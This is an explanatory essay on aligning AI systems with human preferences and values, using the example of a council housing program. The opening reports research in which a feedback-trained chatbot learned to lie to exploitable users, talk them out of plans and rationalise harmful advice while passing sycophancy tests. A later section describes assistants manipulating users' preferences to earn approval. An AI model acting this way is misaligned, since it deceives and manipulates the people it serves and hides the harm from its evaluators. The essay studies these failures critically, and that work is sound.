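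The harm was also hard to detect. With 2 per cent of users affected, the trained model scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data did little to prevent the harm, even when they made up as much as three quarters of the data. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the lies, but the assistant learned to talk users out of the trip, for example by raising doubts about the weather.

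These users were programs that the researchers had instructed to give bad feedback, so the experiment shows that a model can learn through training to find and exploit such users, but not how common they are. Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority is enough, and a service with hundreds of millions of users very likely has some who reward an assistant for encouraging a bad habit.

### When the system can change what people want

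An assistant can earn approval by changing the user's preferences as well as by exploiting the ones they already have. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a woman, Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for junk food. The assistant has learned to maximise her future satisfaction, and it soothes her worries about her health because that satisfies her more than nagging does. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling content. She approves of this result, although it would have horrified her at the start.

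The authors represent this by letting the scoring rule vary with the person's state of mind. If θₜ is the state of mind at step t, one natural total is

R(θ₀) + R(θ₁) + R(θ₂) + …

where each term is the score that the person gives that step at the time. In their main example, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob now hates this and scores it −100, but it turns him into a believer, and as a believer he scores it +100. If leaving him alone scores 0, two steps of conspiracy theories come to −100 + 100 = 0, which gains nothing. Three steps come to 100. An assistant that plans at least three steps ahead should therefore convert Bob, even though he would refuse if anyone asked him first.

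Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to fix this by choosing more carefully which Bob does the scoring, and find faults in all of them. The table lists six of the eight.

| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The system gains by making him easier to please |
| The person at the end | His earlier objections count for nothing |
| The person at the start | The system holds him to views he would have outgrown |
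| The person he would have become without the system | The system has no reason to help him become wiser than that |
| One version of him that somebody treats as correct | Somebody has to choose that version |
| Every version of him, each with a veto | The system may be able to do nothing at all |

Ordinary preference learning for language models has been likened to letting a person judge an AI's influence after it has changed them, because people rate a reply after it has had a chance to persuade them. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition is one attempt to pick a single correct version of the person to do the judging. A veto rule would instead allow an action only if every version of the person would rate it at least as highly as being left alone. That would stop the assistant from converting Bob, but it might also stop a tutor from helping a boy who hates mathematics to enjoy it.

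The boy could score the tutor's first lesson −100 and later ones +100, the same scores Bob gives the conspiracy assistant. Most people would still approve of the tutor, because he gives the boy reasons and an ability the boy can test for himself. Whether an influence is legitimate therefore depends on something the scores don't measure. Carroll and colleagues do not think this makes the problem hopeless. People help friends whose wishes change without a theory of whose wishes count, and AI systems might reach similarly acceptable compromises.

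### Preferences as a stand-in for values

If approval is this unreliable, researchers who train systems on it need to explain what it is supposed to indicate. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) looked for such an explanation in 94 papers on value alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act on human values. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, they report that 79 per cent of the papers neither defined nor described values and 82 per cent used preferences as a stand-in for them. Only 9 per cent based values on principles, and 91 per cent did not say which people's values they meant.

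The choice of papers probably inflates the figure for preferences. Smart and colleagues started with four well-known papers, collected 576 that cited them between 2016 and 2024, and kept the 94 that discussed values seriously. One of the four is *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, and two of the others trained language models on human feedback, so papers that cite them are likely to use preferences. The sample also leaves out everything from 2025 and 2026.

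The coding is another weakness. Two authors read each paper and answered the same 15 questions about it, but they resolved only some of their disagreements. They put their overall agreement at around 85 per cent, but the figures they list for the individual questions average about 70 per cent. They agreed 85.5 per cent of the time on whether a paper relied on preferences or principles, and 75.1 per cent of the time on whether it defined values. The second figure is not far above chance, because most papers got the same answer. They agreed only 51 per cent of the time on whether papers treat values as fixed or changing, so their finding that 53 per cent treat them as fixed means very little.

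Much of the best-known technical work seems to use preferences without explaining why they should count. Some researchers do this deliberately. Smart and colleagues quote one paper that sets the philosophical questions aside because its aim is to prevent catastrophic failures, and another that says its model follows the preferences of "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)". An engineer who says this openly has made no mistake about values, but a company makes one if it then advertises the model as aligned with human values in general.

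Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would replace preferences with standards that people agree on for each role an AI system plays. Their criticism of preferences was a starting point for the review.

### Is the fault only in hasty feedback?

A defender of stated preferences can reply that a thumbs-up is a poor way to ask people what they want. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people asked for truthfulness from AI more often than anything else. On this view, the April 2025 update followed users' quick reactions to single replies rather than their stated preferences, and those reactions conflicted with what people say when they think about AI in general. The Decoder reported that OpenAI gave a similar explanation at the time, saying it had put too much emphasis on short-term feedback and underestimated how preferences develop over time.

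This defence accounts for the GPT-4o case fairly well. Users in the trial liked the model, but once many more people were using it, two days of feedback and other signals helped convince OpenAI that something was wrong.

Some evidence also suggests that different questions would produce better feedback. People who chose the sycophantic system from among three did so mostly because they felt understood, and usefulness did not explain their choice. A developer who asked which system gave the most useful advice might therefore have got a different result. Waiting longer for feedback can also help. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which wins a click now but makes people trust a site less later. A system will choose clickbait if it looks only one step ahead, but not if it counts later visits. They report that YouTube explored planning over longer periods partly for this reason.

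Collecting feedback later helps when the user has had time to notice a problem. The nurse might give a letting site a thumbs-up on the day she signs for the flat above the bar and a thumbs-down a week later, and the later rating would be the better guide. But Alice would still give her assistant a thumbs-up after a year, because by then it had changed what she wanted. Looking further ahead also gave Bob's assistant the incentive to convert him. Feedback over a longer period therefore corrects for users' ignorance and haste, but it can also increase the reward an assistant gets for influencing them.

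Asking users to rate advice after a delay also doesn't help the other people it affects. Someone who was advised not to apologise to a friend might be just as pleased with that advice a month later, particularly if the friend had stopped calling and the user never heard that they were hurt.

Developers can reduce sycophancy without relying on users to ask for it. In Naveed and Fain's tests, instructions alone raised accuracy under pressure from 59.6 to 81.9 per cent. They also lowered ratings, which a company that competes for users may not want to accept. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to change its training methods and its models' standing instructions. Experts told Fortune (2025) that such targeted fixes might bring small improvements but that a full solution would require bigger changes to how companies develop and train models. None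 of the experiments here trained a system on slower or more considered feedback and then checked whether its users were better off, so the case for better feedback is still mostly theoretical.

### What developers tell their systems to do

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its AI model, Claude, also describe how far the companies' systems should look beyond what a user asks for.

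The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 sets a standard close to informed preference. To be helpful, Claude should consider the user's immediate request, the final goal behind it, and the standards the user takes for granted. It should also give weight to the user's long-term flourishing. People may still rely on Claude in ways they would endorse on reflection, as when someone wants working code and doesn't want to learn programming.

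OpenAI asks its models to follow the spirit of an instruction as well as the wording, and to push back politely if a request seems to go against the user's best interests. It addresses wellbeing more through specific rules, including one against sycophancy and, since late 2025, one about supporting users' ties with other people, while Anthropic makes wellbeing part of what it means by help. The two approaches often lead to the same behaviour, since both companies want the system to voice concern and then respect the user's decision about her own life.

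Writing a rule down does not ensure that a model will follow it. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy in April 2025, but the company had no test for it that could have stopped the release. OpenAI has since said that it will add such tests and block launches over behaviour problems even when users like the model.

A system's effect on wellbeing is harder to test than its flattery, because a person who compares two replies rarely finds out how the user's life went afterwards. The system's own explanations are a poor substitute for that information. When Williams and colleagues let their trained chatbot write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing.

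## Whose values should count when people disagree

An assistant that served its user's wellbeing perfectly could still treat other people badly. Following the user's preferences doesn't determine how it should treat everyone else, and in many organisations the user isn't the person with the most at stake. In the housing office, the applicants who need homes have more at stake than the letting officer who uses the system.

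### How much say each group gets

Suppose the council decides that managers and applicants should both have a say in choosing the rule. The managers put a weight of 0.7 on speed and the applicants put 0.3. If the managers get a share s of the say and the applicants get the rest, the combined weight on speed is

0.7s + 0.3(1 − s) = 0.3 + 0.4s

Rule A, which fills flats as fast as possible, beats rule B, which goes by need, only if this weight is above 0.5. That happens when s is more than one half. The council could set s in several ways:

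| How the council sets s | s | Weight on speed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whoever commissions the program decides | 1 | 0.70 | Rule A |
| Each group gets half | 0.5 | 0.50 | Tie |
| Each person counts once (10 managers, 1,990 applicants) | 0.005 | 0.302 | Rule B |

Each of these is defensible. The managers answer for the budget, giving each group half stops the larger one from outweighing the smaller, and counting each person once treats everybody alike. But no fact about flats or applicants shows which is right, so choosing s is a judgement about values. Voting on s would only raise the question of who votes, as it did in the hospital. The council would also have to decide whether anyone else gets a share, such as next year's applicants or people in hostels who never got onto the list.

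Averaging has a further cost. With s at one half, the program weighs speed and need equally, which neither group thinks is right.

### What Arrow's theorem does and does not rule out

Most people find it easier to rank three rules than to put a number on speed, so the council might collect rankings instead. Suppose it adds rule D, which gives each flat to whoever has waited longest, and allows three groups one vote each:

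| Group | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | A (speed) | D (waiting time) | B (need) |
| Applicants in urgent need | B (need) | A (speed) | D (waiting time) |
| Applicants who have waited for years | D (waiting time) | B (need) | A (speed) |

Two of the three groups prefer A to D, two prefer D to B, and two prefer B to A. Whichever rule the council picks, a majority would rather have a different one. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century.

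In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that the trouble goes beyond majority voting. He considered every method of turning individual rankings into a group ranking, and asked for four things:

- The method works for any rankings people may have, and always gives a complete ranking without cycles.
- If everyone ranks one option above another, the group does too.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two, whatever they think of a third.
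- No one person's ranking always prevails over everybody else's.

No method meets all four conditions when there are three or more options. Gabriel reports in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* that Amartya Sen called conditions of this kind "very mild".

The theorem applies only to choices among three or more options, and only to methods that must work for every set of preferences. It therefore does not prove that no group decision can be fair, though people sometimes cite it as proof of this. Majority voting works when there are two options, and it can work with more when preferences follow certain patterns. For example, if the council is deciding how many days tenants should have to appeal, and each person likes an option less the further it is from his or her favourite, majority voting produces no cycle.

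Another way out is to use more information than rankings contain. The housing office does this when it asks for weights and scores. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe a theorem of Harsanyi's from 1955 that researchers often cite in favour of this approach. Suppose that each person's preferences are consistent enough to represent as a utility function, a number for how much that person prefers each outcome. Suppose too that an AI system's preferences are equally consistent, that everybody holds the same beliefs about the facts, and that the system prefers whatever everyone prefers. Then the system must rank outcomes by a weighted sum:

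U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

The theorem does not determine the weights, so the council would still have to choose something like s. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights, reasoning that an impartial person should imagine having an equal chance of being anyone. But equal weights are meaningful only if everyone's numbers are on the same scale, and putting them on the same scale requires the comparisons between people that Harsanyi admitted might rest on too little information.

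Designers can also give up one of Arrow's conditions, and developers who use preference learning have often done so, perhaps without noticing. According to work that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite, pooling comparisons from many people is equivalent to a Borda count, a voting rule that gives each option a point for every option ranked below it. This breaks the third condition. Suppose five people rank three replies to a man who asks whether to lend his brother money. Three of them rank the frank reply first, the tactful one second and the evasive one last. The other two rank the tactful reply first, the evasive one second and the frank one last.

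If developers compare only the frank and tactful replies, the frank one wins by three to two. If they also include the evasive reply, which nobody ranked first, the tactful one wins 7 of its 10 comparisons and the frank one wins 6, so they train the assistant to be tactful instead.

### The Moral Machine and the German rule

The Moral Machine was a website that asked visitors what a self-driving car should do if its brakes failed and somebody was bound to die. Visitors chose between two outcomes at a time, such as the car staying on course and killing an elderly pedestrian or swerving and killing a child. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported about 40 million decisions by people in 233 countries and territories. The three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for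 the young was much weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries and stronger in a group of mostly Latin American ones.

A year earlier, an ethics commission appointed by the German transport ministry had ruled that preference out. Its rules for automated driving prohibit any distinction between potential victims by personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental condition. They allow manufacturers to program cars to reduce the number of injuries in general, but not to weigh one victim against another.

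Reasonable arguments support following the public here. Everyone who uses the roads bears the risk, so everyone has some claim to influence the rule. A child who dies usually loses more years of life than an older person does. Favouring the young also differs from favouring one sex, because anyone who lives long enough is young and later old. Awad and colleagues also warn that officials who give children no special status should expect strong protests the first time a car sacrifices a child.

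The commission's position rests on the idea that each person has an equal claim not to be killed, regardless of age. Germany's constitutional court had reasoned similarly in 2006, when it struck down a law that let the air force shoot down a hijacked passenger plane. The Moral Machine's other results also make it awkward to argue from popularity alone. Visitors tended to spare people of higher social status, and the low-status characters were homeless. Anyone who wants cars to favour children because most people do must explain, without appealing to what most people prefer, why cars should not also favour executives over homeless people.

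The 40 million decisions are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because the participants were an unrepresentative group of volunteers, mostly men in their twenties and thirties who had been to college. The website also made visitors choose who would die. When Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, let people say instead that the car should treat both sides equally, they overwhelmingly wanted it to ignore age, sex and status. So the public may agree with the German commission, and much of the apparent conflict may have come from the way the website asked the question.

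### Principles that people can share

Gabriel argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* that people can be wrong about what is right, so studying their choices cannot by itself show what an AI system ought to do. Even if someone found the true moral theory, he argues, evidence and reasoning would not persuade everybody else, so building it into a powerful technology would impose it on them. He looks instead for principles that people with different values can each endorse, possibly for different reasons, and suggests three ways to find them.

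One approach is to look for principles that already have wide support, such as human rights. Scholars have found justifications for these in African, Islamic, Confucian and Western thought. Rights against mistreatment have the most support, but they guide few decisions and wouldn't settle, for example, which of two applicants a housing office should give a flat to. Rights to goods such as housing and health care offer more guidance, but fewer people accept them.

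Lists of principles written for AI have similar difficulties. Gabriel cites a review of 84 such documents by Jobin and colleagues, which found that they converged on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but differed about what these words meant and whom they applied to. Companies had written the largest share, and few came from Africa, Central Asia, or South and Central America.

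His second suggestion uses Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles without knowing their own position or beliefs. Gabriel thinks they would want AI to be safe and open to human control, and might oppose large gaps between those who gain from it and those who lose. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles* reports five experiments with 2,508 people on a small version of this choice. Participants chose a principle for an AI assistant that would help members of a group, some of whom were worse placed than others. Those who did not know their own position more often told the assistant to help the worst-off, and were more likely to stand by their choice after learning their position. This supports the idea that people are fairer when they don't know their own interests, but a veil is much harder to set up for a housing list than for a game, because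 applicants already know how badly they are housed.

The third suggestion is to let people discuss and vote on principles. Gabriel thinks voting can add legitimacy, because people have then endorsed the principles rather than only been shown good reasons for them. He accepts that this raises the earlier problems again, since someone must decide who votes and how.

Agreed principles also leave a lot of discretion to whoever applies them. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, cites findings that in a substantial share of the comparisons people make when labelling training data, the principles conflict or favour neither reply. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) reports that even when the principles agree on an answer, annotators often choose another. In its experiment, freedom of expression consistently ranked below working instructions such as "be helpful", although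 nobody had voted for that order.

Judges also have discretion, but courts limit it by giving reasons, treating similar cases alike and allowing appeals. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* argues that AI developers have no equivalent safeguards. A housing office could add such safeguards by publishing how its program ranked past cases in which need and waiting time conflicted, and by letting applicants challenge the pattern in those rankings.

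### Standards for the role a system plays

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would stop treating preferences as the target altogether. Their argument has several steps:

1. **Preferences come from something deeper.** People work out what they prefer from their values and reasons. A list of what the nurse prefers does not record that she wants to live near her father out of a sense of duty.
2. **Some values have no common measure.** She may be unable to say how much rent is worth an hour a week with her father. Training a system to maximise a single reward assumes that she can always rank her options, so it may supply a ranking she doesn't have.
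3. **Consistency does not make a preference acceptable.** The standard theory of rational choice tells people how to satisfy their preferences, including cruel ones. It gives no account of which preferences they should have.
4. **Preferences vary.** They change over time, from one setting to another and under the influence of other people. Better information can settle some of the resulting conflicts, but not those that come from drift, addiction or a deliberate change of life, so something other than preference must decide them.
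5. **Adding up many people's preferences makes these problems worse.** It requires comparisons between people as well as within one person, and it can mix answers to different questions.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of an AI system that writes stories copied from copyrighted work, and suggest that copyright holders might have a veto. Most users may say they would enjoy the system, but their answers are not evidence about whether it should exist, and a developer who averages them has confused the two questions. Likewise, if most raters do not notice a kind of abuse aimed at a minority, averaging their ratings will teach a system that the abuse is harmless. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the people it targets, who have more at stake and often know more about the harm.

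They also object to having one powerful system maximise the satisfaction of everybody's preferences. It would have to make calculations that central planners could not manage, no company or government would have an incentive to build it impartially, and whoever controlled it would hold enormous power. These are strong objections to a single system running the world's affairs, but they have little bearing on a housing office that averages two sets of weights.

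One proposed alternative to following stated preferences is to ask what someone in the system's role ought to do. By this standard, a good assistant does not assume it knows what a person wants. When two options are hard to compare, it helps the person understand them without pretending that one is better. It pays attention to the values behind a request, lets those values change without manipulating them, and refuses to harm other people. A self-driving car has a different role and should follow the rules of the road.

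Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think developers already do something like this, whatever they call it. The people who compare replies usually judge which one is more helpful, truthful or harmless, rather than which one they would enjoy, so their answers are evidence about a standard. On this view, the letting site can use the boxes the nurse ticks to learn what would suit her, while the standard of a good letting agent requires it to mention the bar downstairs.

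Roles are not neutral, however. Some decades ago, many people might have thought that a good letting officer turned away unmarried mothers. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* notes that anyone who appeals to rules about what each party may claim must also ask who should set them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that everyone with a stake should negotiate the standards. If that means bargaining, the managers will get a better deal because they have a stronger fallback, as billing did in the hospital with its guarantee of 40 hours. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore lean towards Scanlon's more demanding test, under which a standard must be one that nobody could reasonably reject.

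Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also consider what happens if people fail to agree. When a system hardly affects anyone but its user, people can use different ones, so two friends who disagree about what makes a good writing assistant can each have the one they want. When systems do affect others, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope that people will at least agree on minimum standards of safety, and they argue that agreeing on rules is easier than agreeing on a scale for comparing everybody's preferences. They are probably right about that, but the housing applicants can't each run their own allocation program because they are competing for the same flats, and a minimum standard doesn't determine which of them should get one.

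For some roles, the law already sets standards, so nobody has to negotiate new ones. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that a company running an AI assistant over many conversations has a fiduciary relationship with its users, like that of a trustee, because it controls how the assistant behaves and what it remembers. The company would then owe them loyalty, care, good faith and candour, even if no user had been harmed. This standard clearly rules out having the assistant flatter a user to keep her subscribed. It helps less when the user's interests conflict with someone else's, because the company owes its loyalty to the user.

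### Treating claims fairly

The people outside that relationship are central to *A Matter of Principle?*, by Gabriel and the philosopher Geoff Keeling. In a 2025 talk on the paper, Gabriel criticised the common aims of making AI systems follow human intentions and making them "helpful, honest and harmless". He argued that both aims are incomplete because they give too little guidance when a system works in many settings with several parties. He also thought the usual justification for them was the wrong kind, because it leaves out the need to justify a system's behaviour to the people it affects.

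A housing program could be helpful and honest to the managers and still leave an applicant in a mouldy room with no explanation she could accept. Calling the program harmless would not resolve this, because giving the flat to one applicant always leaves another without it. Gabriel and Keeling propose that systems follow principles that result from a fair process. By that standard, a program could do exactly what its users intended and still fail, if its rules came from a process that excluded some people's claims.

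How demanding the process should be depends on what the system is for. Gabriel argued in 2022 that when AI becomes part of public institutions, it must meet a standard of public justification, support citizens' rights and produce fair outcomes, with particular attention to the worst-off. These requirements apply to the housing program, but not to a program that helps one person choose a bicycle.

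A fair process still requires some estimate of how strong each claim is. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk that builds on Gabriel's approach, argues for some randomness in automated decisions. It draws on the philosopher John Broome's theory that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength. If Amina's claim to the flat is three times as strong as Brian's, a lottery could give her a 75 per cent chance and him a 25 per cent chance. A program that always ranks by need would give Brian no chance against Amina or any other applicant needier than him. If every council in the country used the same program, he couldn't improve his chances by moving.

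If Amina's child has severe asthma, a one-in-four risk that the lottery gives the flat to Brian seems too great to accept for the sake of fairness to him. A lottery is more attractive when claims are nearly equal, or when the office measures them too roughly for a small difference in score to be reliable.

Gabriel and Keeling's approach relies on the authority of a fair process, and critics can ask where that authority comes from. In his 2020 paper, Gabriel warned against tying AI too closely to present-day morality, which may accept serious injustices, as earlier moralities did. Appeals to hypothetical agreement also face the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's objection to Rawls that a hypothetical contract is not a contract at all. If Brian never agreed to the rule, the fact that he would have agreed to it behind a veil of ignorance doesn't bind him as a promise would.

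A defender can answer that agreement does not make a rule right. Brian may believe that waiting time should come first and still accept a rule based on need if he had a real chance to argue against it, the office gave him reasons, and he can reopen the question later. People accept elections they lose for much the same reasons. The hypothetical version instead tests whether the reasons would still look good to someone with no stake in the result. Neither answer covers someone who had no chance to take part and cannot reopen the question, such as an applicant who joins the list next year under a rule the council has fixed for a decade.

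### Richer models of what people value

Even a fair process can go wrong if the information that reaches it is poor. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes how a wish can lose its meaning as it passes up through an organisation. Someone joins a social network because she wants close friendships. The recommendation system records how much she clicks, the company counts daily users, and investors look at quarterly revenue. Each measure is somewhat related to the one before it, but the last contains no information about friendship.

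Edelman and colleagues blame this partly on how designers represent values. A preference ordering records that a user chose to scroll, but not whether she enjoyed it, gave in to pressure or couldn't stop. It also leaves out people's reasons. If one group says that free speech helps people find the truth and another says that abuse drives people out of the conversation, each can respond to the other's argument. An ordering records only that they rank two policies differently, which makes their disagreement look like a difference in taste.

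Written principles can express reasons, and developers now use them widely, but Edelman and colleagues think that plain text is too loose. It can hold a slogan as easily as a value, and developers have to keep patching vague wording when it fails in a new case. They would give values more structure, in what they call thick models of value. Such a model should do three things:

- distinguish lasting values from passing tastes, pressure and addiction
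- represent things people value together, such as trust within a community
- carry the reasons for a value, so that a system can apply it in new situations

For example, a user might ask an assistant for help with her health. An assistant that treated health as a quantity to maximise might plan for the longest possible life, while one with a richer model might find out that she cares about having the energy to enjoy her days.

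In the housing office, such a model would have to record what the neighbours mean by "the area's character", so people could criticise their wish to keep out families on benefits.

But somebody has to distinguish values from tastes and addictions. Edelman and colleagues want to identify values that most people would recognise as legitimate, which could work against a minority whose way of life looks like a compulsion to outsiders. For example, a monk's fasting and an eating disorder can look alike on a chart of meals. They reply that a thick model is like a grammar, which limits what counts as a sentence without determining what anyone says. They add that correcting preferences also takes outside judgements, and that it's better to make those openly.

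That reply is partly fair, but a grammar that ruled out some people's sentences would not be neutral between speakers. Edelman and colleagues also describe the approach as still mostly theoretical, with few working examples. Even a better description of two values doesn't rank them. The applicants who have waited longest and those in urgent need may understand each other's reasons perfectly and still want different rules.

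### Asking the public

AI companies have also tried asking people directly. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 American adults to help write principles for a chatbot. The organisers chose them to resemble the population in age, sex, income and region. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on each other's statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers kept statements that had support across groups with different voting patterns, merged those that overlapped and reworded the resulting list as instructions.

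About half of the ideas in the public's list matched Anthropic's own principles. The public's list put more emphasis on impartiality and on making the chatbot accessible to people with disabilities. The researchers trained one model on each list. The models did about equally well on language and mathematics tests, and the one trained on the public's list showed less bias on a test covering nine social characteristics. In 2024 Anthropic added a disability rights principle from this research to the principles it used for Claude 3, its publicly released model.

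In 2023 OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to design ways for the public to influence AI systems. Most of the teams aimed to produce general principles, according to *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, which objects that it is often unclear whether a system has upheld a principle, or what it should do when two principles conflict. In 2025 OpenAI instead asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank possible replies to difficult requests, and compared their rankings with its Model Spec. It reported that the participants largely agreed with the document. It revised some passages where they disagreed, and postponed or rejected other changes they favoured.

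These exercises did change what the companies wrote, if only slightly. The exercises are better at finding agreement than at settling disagreements, because a method that keeps only widely supported statements drops the rest. *Beyond Preferences* (2026), a study of how to derive principles from people's reasons, proposes judging the resulting lists by their clarity, their coherence and the demanding standard that everyone under their authority could accept them. A thousand people's votes are some evidence of whether a list meets that standard, but not much evidence of whether it would be acceptable to people the sample hardly includes.

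An official count in January 2024 found that about 23 of every 10,000 people in the United States were homeless, so a representative sample of 1,000 would include two or three. If Los Angeles used such a sample to decide how to allocate scarce housing, nearly all the respondents would have homes. The organisers could instead recruit several hundred homeless people and require any allocation rule to win a majority both among them and among everyone else. That would give the homeless participants a veto, and the organisers would need to explain why this group should have one and landlords should not. They could say that homeless people have the most to lose, a reason landlords could examine and dispute.

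The companies also kept the final decision after consulting the public, so in the terms of the housing example, the managers' share of the say was still 1. A company can fairly say that it is legally responsible for its products and shouldn't have to adopt a dangerous rule because 1,000 people liked it. It could still commit in advance to adopting any rule that passes a stated level of support, list the exceptions before anyone votes, and publish its reasons whenever it uses an exception.
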